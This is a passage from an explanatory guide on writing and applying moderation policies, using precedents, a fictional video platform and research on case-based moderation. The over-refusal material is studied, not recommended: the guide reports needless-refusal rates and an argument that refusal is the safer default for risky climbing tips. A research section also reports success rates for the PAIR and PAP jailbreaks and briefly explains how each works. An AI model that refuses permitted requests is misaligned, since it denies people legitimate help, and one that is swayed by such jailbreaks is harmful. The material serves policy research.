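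Benjamin Cardozo, who had called for a ministry of justice in 1921 and had since joined the Supreme Court, wrote the opinion. According to insidelegal's *Summary of Pokora v. Wabash Ry. Co., S. Ct U.S. 1934* (2017), he reasoned that getting out to look is an uncommon precaution and may not help. A train at 30 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in half a minute, so a train that was out of sight may have arrived by the time the driver is back in his seat. Another may come from the other direction while he looks one way. In a sentence quoted in a later judgment on Leagle, Cardozo wrote that courts do set standards of careful conduct, but that such standards are "taken over from the facts of life". Caution is most urgent where there is no experience from which a standard could have grown.

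Holmes hadn't really followed the idea of turning repeated decisions into rules, so the two cases don't refute it. Drivers commonly slowed down and looked, but they didn't usually climb out of their trucks, and no long series of verdicts had required them to. He took one accident and wrote a requirement that would have prevented it. Policy authors can make the same mistake after one alarming video. Requiring stunt videos to display a safety certificate would settle many disputes, but if no uploader has one, the rule would block harmless videos and might make nobody safer.

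Policy writers can check a proposed rule against past rulings. If reviewers have ruled on 60 news clips and allowed 55 of them for much the same reason, a rule that allows such clips records an existing practice, and the other five show where it may need an exception. If the rulings are split evenly, any rule will be a new decision. Even 60 matching rulings might share a mistake, so somebody should ask whether the reviewers' reason is a good one.

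*Pokora* also shows that a bad rule can do harm until it is corrected. The courts took seven years to narrow this one. The platform could correct its text in days, but its model might apply the bad sentence to more cases in an afternoon than the American courts heard in those seven years.

### Deciding the three cases on the video platform

The arguments, the sum and the history suggest asking how often a question comes up, whether reviewers already agree on the answer, what a mistake costs, whether the model can observe the fact that matters, and who needs to know the answer in advance. For the platform's three cases, again with invented figures, the answers might look like this:

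| | News clip | Stunt team's trailer | Tips on climbing a crane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar cases | 50 a week | one a month | 30 a week |
| Reviewers' decisions | Nearly all allow it | Too few to tell | Split over values |
| Cost of a mistake | Usually small; a reviewer can restore the clip | Moderate | Small for a wrong refusal, possibly a death for a wrong answer |
| Deciding fact | Visible in the footage | Safety measures, mostly off camera | The user's purpose, which the model can't verify |
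| Who needs to know | Broadcasters | A few professional teams | Many users |

The policy text should include an exception for news clips like this one. At 50 cases a week, the platform reaches the break-even number of 600 in 12 weeks, and broadcasters can plan their coverage around a published exception. The exception should cover straightforward reports, while a report in which the climber explains his route floor by floor can go to a reviewer until the platform has seen enough similar reports to know when detail becomes instruction.

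A person should decide the trailer case. At one trailer a month, 600 cases would take 50 years to arrive, and even a rule that cost a tenth as much would need five years of cases to be worth writing. The model can't detect whether an editor removed the performers' harnesses from the picture, but a reviewer can write to the team and ask. Leaving the decision to a reviewer makes it somewhat less predictable, so the platform can offer to look at scripts before filming and record rulings to keep later ones consistent. If trailers started to arrive every day, the case for a written rule would be stronger.

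The request for tips on climbing a crane is harder. It comes up often enough to favor a rule, but reviewers are split on how to answer it. More rulings won't resolve the split, since the reviewers understand the provision and disagree about what adults should be free to do. Whoever is responsible for the platform's policy has to decide that. Whether the rule refuses or allows such tips matters as much as how clearly it is written. Refusing tips for climbing structures closed to the public will sometimes mean turning away a trainee crane operator, who can ask an employer instead, while allowing them will sometimes mean helping a teenager climb the crane. If the decision-makers share the reviewers' doubts, refusal is the safer rule, with escalation for users who say they work on the site.

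Until they decide, reviewers will have to handle the requests, but someone who asks a chatbot a question won't wait a day for the answer. The platform therefore has to write at least a temporary instruction for the assistant, such as to decline to give the tips, say that a person can review the request, and suggest a climbing gym.

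## Recording decisions as precedents or reading instructions instead of changing the rule

The video platform's reviewers will see about twelve stunt trailers a year, too few to justify a written rule. The platform can instead keep each ruling as a precedent, a recorded decision that guides later decisions in similar cases. For other provisions, it can add interpretive guidance, which tells readers how to read a rule without changing its wording. One such instruction is "Apply the ordinary meaning of the words and don't guess at their purpose."

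### Deciding a case by a vote of earlier ones

A system that works from precedents doesn't need the policy in its prompt at all. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, describe one for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform. It sorts posts into four levels, from "safe" to "high risk", by how far they stir up hostility between men and women:

1. A model called NoteCap turns the post, including any images, video and speech, into structured fields. It copies out six to eight suspicious sentences or fragments word for word, summarizes the main claim, and names the topic, the subtopic and the type of expression, such as a complaint.
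2. A second model converts the fields into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. The system retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000. Each stored case has a label, a rationale and its own similarity threshold.
4. Every retrieved case that reaches its threshold casts one vote for its label. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a person.

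The thresholds stop loosely related cases from voting. Lu and colleagues set each threshold by checking how many violations it helped catch and how many safe posts it wrongly flagged. A case that is risky because of hints rather than open insults gets a higher threshold, so it votes only on very similar posts.

Suppose the video platform uses this method, and a student newspaper uploads a report about a climb up a bridge. With four retrieved cases instead of 16, the vote might go like this:

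| Past case | Label | Similarity | Threshold | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News clip about the skyscraper climb | Allowed | 0.86 | 0.80 | Allowed |
| Rooftop jump with the title "Breaking news" | Violation | 0.84 | 0.88 | None |
| Local report on a crane climb | Allowed | 0.81 | 0.78 | Allowed |
| Montage of bridge climbs set to music | Violation | 0.79 | 0.75 | Violation |

The report stays up by two votes to one. If the platform later decides that news reports must leave out footage of the climb, reviewers change the two "allowed" labels to "violation". The same report would then come down by three votes to none, without anyone retraining a model or editing a prompt.

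### What the test of CaseLaw measured

Twenty expert moderators labeled 50,000 posts for the experiment. Of these, 40,000 were for building the system and 5,000 for the final test. The researchers then simulated a policy change by adding four exemptions, including one for factual posts about a single person that don't generalize to all men or all women. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts.

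The table gives precision (the share of posts placed at a level that belong there) and recall (the share of posts belonging at a level that the system places there), averaged over the four levels.

| Method | Original policy | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, no past cases | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |
| Retrieved cases in the prompt, labels never updated | 64.9% / 64.9% | 54.1% / 53.8% |
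| Model trained on labeled posts | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
| Class-RAG, a trained model that also receives retrieved cases | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |

CaseLaw's 17-point lead after the change is hard to interpret because its library had the new labels. One rival method kept its old labels by design, and Lu and colleagues don't report retraining the other two on the new ones. The lead of about five points under the original policy is a fairer measure of the method.

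The prompt with only the policy did worst, but the experiment tried only one such prompt on one model. Nobody revised the policy's wording after seeing which posts the model misjudged, so the experiment doesn't compare precedents with a well-tested policy. The system also still depends on a written policy, because the moderators needed one to label the posts and needed the four exemptions written out to relabel them.

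Lu and colleagues give no figures for cost or speed, but the method takes a lot of labor. Besides the 50,000 labeled posts, they needed 100,000 annotated posts to train NoteCap, a one-time step. They also rechecked a random tenth of the policy labels and sent batches back unless agreement exceeded 95%. They ran the experiments on a server with 32 high-end graphics processors.

Relabeling also takes time. If the 10,000 changed posts were spread evenly, about 8,000 were in the library. Relabeling those at a minute each would take one moderator about 133 hours, plus the time spent on cases that turn out to need no change. Searching by keyword and by similarity to sample posts narrows the list, but people still have to read the results.

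A smaller library costs less but performs worse. The average F1 was 64.0% with 1,000 cases, 72.3% with 5,000 and 83.8% with 40,000. The platform's twelve trailers a year will never be enough for a vote like this, but a reviewer can easily read all twelve before ruling on the next. Automatic voting therefore suits questions that come up often, which are also the questions where a written rule is most likely to be worth writing.

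### When people have to follow precedents

An earlier version of the idea let whoever was deciding judge which cases were similar. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) proposed a method in which a computer retrieves similar past cases, and a person or a language model marks each one as a precedent or as not applicable. The final decision then follows from the rulings in the cases marked as precedents.

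Chen and Zhang tested the method with 35 members of three Reddit communities, who judged whether a comment should stay up. Another 60 people rated how toxic social media posts were, on a scale from 1 to 5. One group of these raters had seen toxic content online, and the other had also been its target. Everyone worked from either written guidelines or 15 retrieved cases, and the researchers compared their answers with the community's actual moderation decisions or the group's earlier ratings.

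Precedents raised people's accuracy significantly in four of the five groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. Language models gained 20.8 to 32.9 points in the same four. In the fifth, AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly, the gains of 3.3 points for people and 10.6 for models could have been due to chance. The researchers suggest that this community's moderators are lenient with ambiguous comments, which may leave less for precedents to clarify.

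Participants also gave their own verdict after reading the cases, without having to follow the ones they had marked. In the four groups where precedents helped, these free verdicts were not significantly better than verdicts from the written guidelines, so the benefit came from making the precedents binding. A platform that only shows reviewers a list of past rulings may therefore gain little consistency. AmItheAsshole was again different, with free verdicts 20 points better than verdicts from the guidelines.

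The comparison gives precedents an advantage because the past cases came from the same record of decisions that supplied the correct answers, whereas nobody had revised the guidelines to match that record. Part of the gap probably exists because the guidelines leave out some of the moderators' practice, and better guidelines might close that part. The model version also needs 15 prompts per decision, one for each retrieved case, while the guidelines need only one.

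### Training on cases instead of detailed rules

Cases can also shape how a model behaves. OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* trains a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared detailed rules of this kind with a short statement of principle combined with illustrative cases. They worry that a model with a rule against helping with cyberattacks would refuse to help a teacher who runs a practice website for students to attack.

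They first put each kind of text in the prompt. The table shows how often three models complied with harmful requests under two *jailbreaks*, techniques for getting a model to comply despite its safety training. PAIR uses another model to repeatedly rephrase the request, and PAP puts the request inside a persuasive false story.

| Model and jailbreak | No safety text | Detailed rules | Short principles and cases |
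|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PAIR | 44.4% | 78.3% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, PAP | 19.4% | 62.3% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, PAIR | 33.6% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, PAP | 39.3% | 51.1% | 38.8% |
| Deepthought-8B, PAIR | 84.0% | 55.8% | 48.4% |
| Deepthought-8B, PAP | 48.7% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

Cases did better than detailed rules in every row. But the two Llama models were mostly safer with no added text, and only Deepthought-8B, which reasons before it answers, clearly benefited from cases or detailed rules. Detailed rules also made all three models less helpful with harmless requests.

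The researchers then trained two of the models on 500 examples of reasoning based on either the detailed rules or the cases. After training, PAIR succeeded against Llama 3 8B 38.0% of the time with rules and 30.5% with cases. For Deepthought-8B, the rates were nearly the same, at 79.9% and 78.6%. Jin and colleagues report that training on cases caused fewer needless refusals than training on rules, but more than no training. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Llama 3 8B's refusals rose from 12.0% to 14.8% and Deepthought-8B's from 11.2% to 13.4%.

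Their final method, CADA, adds reinforcement learning. The model loses a point for complying with a harmful request, gains one for refusing with reasons, and gets nothing for a bare refusal. Needless refusals fell to 10.9% and 8.8%, slightly below the models' original rates. PAIR's success rate fell to 20.4% against Llama 3 8B, but only to 76.2% against Deepthought-8B. Jin and colleagues didn't train a model in the same way on detailed rules, so we can't tell from these results whether using cases caused the improvement.

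The study is weaker evidence about written policies than its title suggests. It tested short principles with cases and detailed rules without cases, but not the other two combinations, so its results don't separate the effect of cases from the effect of length. The researchers suspect that a long list of hazards leads a model to match requests against the list and overlook dangers that aren't on it. If so, a shorter policy might help even without precedents. The cases were also in the prompt alongside the principles, where a policy author would put worked examples, so the results support adding examples to a policy as much as building a library of precedents. The models tested were small or older.

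### Telling models how to read a rule

Luxi He and colleagues tested interpretive guidance in the same paper where they rewrote rules automatically. Five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether chatbot replies complied with each of 56 rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations.

The researchers took the five rules with the most disagreement and had the models judge 5,000 conversations under each, first without guidance and then with each of the 12 reading strategies in the prompt. They gave every model the same strategy to test whether that brought their verdicts closer together. With five models, a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.72 and a three-to-two split has an entropy of 0.97.

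| "Your response must …" | No strategy | Best strategy | Worst strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| clearly recognize a right to universal equality … | 0.81 | 0.55 (treat any list as complete) | 0.79 (ordinary meaning, ignore purpose) |
| indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (give every word an effect) | 0.71 (three strategies tied) |
| demonstrate flexibility and clearly prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (treat any list as complete) | 0.67 (don't stretch the rule to cases it omits) |
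| minimize assumptions about the user … | 0.59 | 0.40 (serve the purpose; reconcile the parts) | 0.55 (treat any list as complete) |
| demonstrate caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 (reconcile the parts) | 0.57 (same word, same meaning) |

Disagreement fell in 55 of the 60 combinations of rule and strategy, and the best strategy for each rule removed between a quarter and a third of the disagreement. Rewriting rules removed far more in the same paper, but the two results aren't comparable because the rewriting result measured disagreement among one model's 12 readings of different rules. The strategies may not account for all of the drop they produced, because the prompts that contained a strategy also warned the models that many rules have ambiguities a judge must resolve.

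No strategy worked best for every rule. Treating lists as complete worked best for the rule on human control and worst for the rule on assumptions. Telling models not to stretch a rule lowered disagreement about the assumptions rule from 0.59 to 0.41, but raised it slightly for the human control rule. This may be because a pancake recipe can satisfy the assumptions rule by assuming nothing about the user, while the human control rule requires a reply to show a preference. One model may decide that the human control rule doesn't apply to recipes, while another fails the recipe for showing no preference.

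A strategy can also create disagreement in cases where the models had agreed. Luxi He and colleagues subtracted the average disagreement a strategy added in these cases from the average it removed in disputed ones. For the rule on humanity's benefit, only one of the 12 strategies removed more than it added by this measure. All 12 still lowered the rule's overall average disagreement, because the models had disagreed on about 86% of its conversations, so the added disagreement affected few cases. On a provision that divides readers once in a thousand cases, the same strategy could add more disagreement overall than it removes.

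Without guidance, all five models leaned on average towards the purpose-based reading when it and the literal reading led to opposite verdicts. But most leaned towards the literal reading on a few rules, including one that requires replies to be ethical and avoid toxicity. The choice of reading instruction therefore changes verdicts as well as agreement. For the rule on assumptions, both the literal and the purpose-based instruction reduced disagreement, so an author can't choose between them by entropy alone.

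Anthropic gives this kind of guidance when it asks Claude to read its constitution as a coherent whole. The strategies most similar to this in the experiment helped with the rule on caution but much less with the rule on human control. They applied to one short rule at a time, so the result is only weak evidence about guidance for a long document.

General guidance can cover provisions that nobody has had time to revise. But if a single provision needs its own reading instruction, rewording the provision is usually simpler. For example, an author who wants readers to treat a list as complete can put "only" in front of it.

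### Objections to precedents

Judging whether two cases are similar requires interpretation. A news report and a stunt titled "Breaking news" may share the same rooftop, the same footage and much the same headline, so somebody has to decide that the relevant difference is whether anyone is reporting. Such choices had a large effect in the CaseLaw experiments. With the same embedding model, precision on safe posts was 66.0% when the system compared raw posts, 73.0% when it compared summaries and 85.6% when it compared NoteCap's fields. Whoever chose the fields helped to decide what counts as similar. If a later policy depends on a fact that the fields don't record, such as a performer's age, relabeling can't fully implement it.

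Still, comparing two videos may be easier than deciding in the abstract whether one "encourages" stunts. Chen and Zhang found gains among people, which is consistent with this. An organisation can also test different descriptions of its cases, as Lu and colleagues did, and ask reviewers which similarity they relied on.

Precedents can also contradict each other. This is a problem in law too, and Rotolo (2025) develops a formal logic for reasoning from inconsistent and incomplete collections of cases. A vote among precedents hides such conflicts, because nine votes to seven produce the same label as sixteen to none. CaseLaw sends a post to a person only when no precedent qualifies or when two labels tie. The platform could also escalate close votes, which would give its policy writers another source of flagged cases.

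After a policy changes, decisions based on old precedents keep following the old policy until somebody updates the precedents. In the CaseLaw test, the method with outdated labels lost about 11 points after the policy change, while the prompt without any past cases lost about four. Relabeling solves this if moderators find every affected case. An outdated sentence in a policy causes the same problem, but it is easier to find than 8,000 outdated labels.

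The people under a policy can't read a database of 40,000 cases. The platform could publish a small selection with reasons, using invented cases where privacy requires it, and show anyone who appeals the precedents that decided their case. But people who appeal see those precedents only after the decision. If many people have to plan around a line of precedents, that alone is a strong reason to write it into the policy.

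### When to write precedents into the text

A line of precedents is consistent enough to add to the policy's text when someone can state it in a sentence that also predicts rulings they didn't use to write it. To test this, the platform's policy writers can draft the sentence from older rulings and check it against newer ones. If 30 newer rulings include no exceptions, the true exception rate could still be almost 10%. If 300 include none, the rate is probably below 1%.

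Those figures hold only if the rulings are independent, and often they aren't. Thirty clips of the same skyscraper climb are closer to one precedent than to 30. Near-duplicates also weaken a library. CaseLaw's F1 fell from 83.8% to 69.5% when they made up three quarters of its cases. If precedents are binding, reviewers will agree with the first ruling whether or not it was right, and after a few months a mistake can look like settled practice. The platform should therefore have some reviewers decide a sample of cases without seeing the precedents, and count only those rulings as evidence of agreement.

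A record of a decision should include the reasons as well as the outcome. If reviewers record only "allowed", a later author can't tell whether they allowed a trailer because of the harnesses, the warning at the start or the fame of the team. In the tutoring project, GPT-5.6 Sol had the experts' written reasons as well as their labels. Communities that discuss cases while drafting their rules, as the students using PolicyCraft did, bring out such reasons early.

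At 50 news clips a week, the platform could collect 300 test rulings in six weeks, half the time the exception would need to become worthwhile. Collecting 30 rulings on trailers would take two and a half years. Reviewers have ruled both ways on the crane requests, so no sentence would predict their next ruling.

Once the exception is in the policy, reviewers should relabel or retire any precedents that contradict it. Otherwise, a system that decides cases from the precedent library could remove a clip that the published policy allows.
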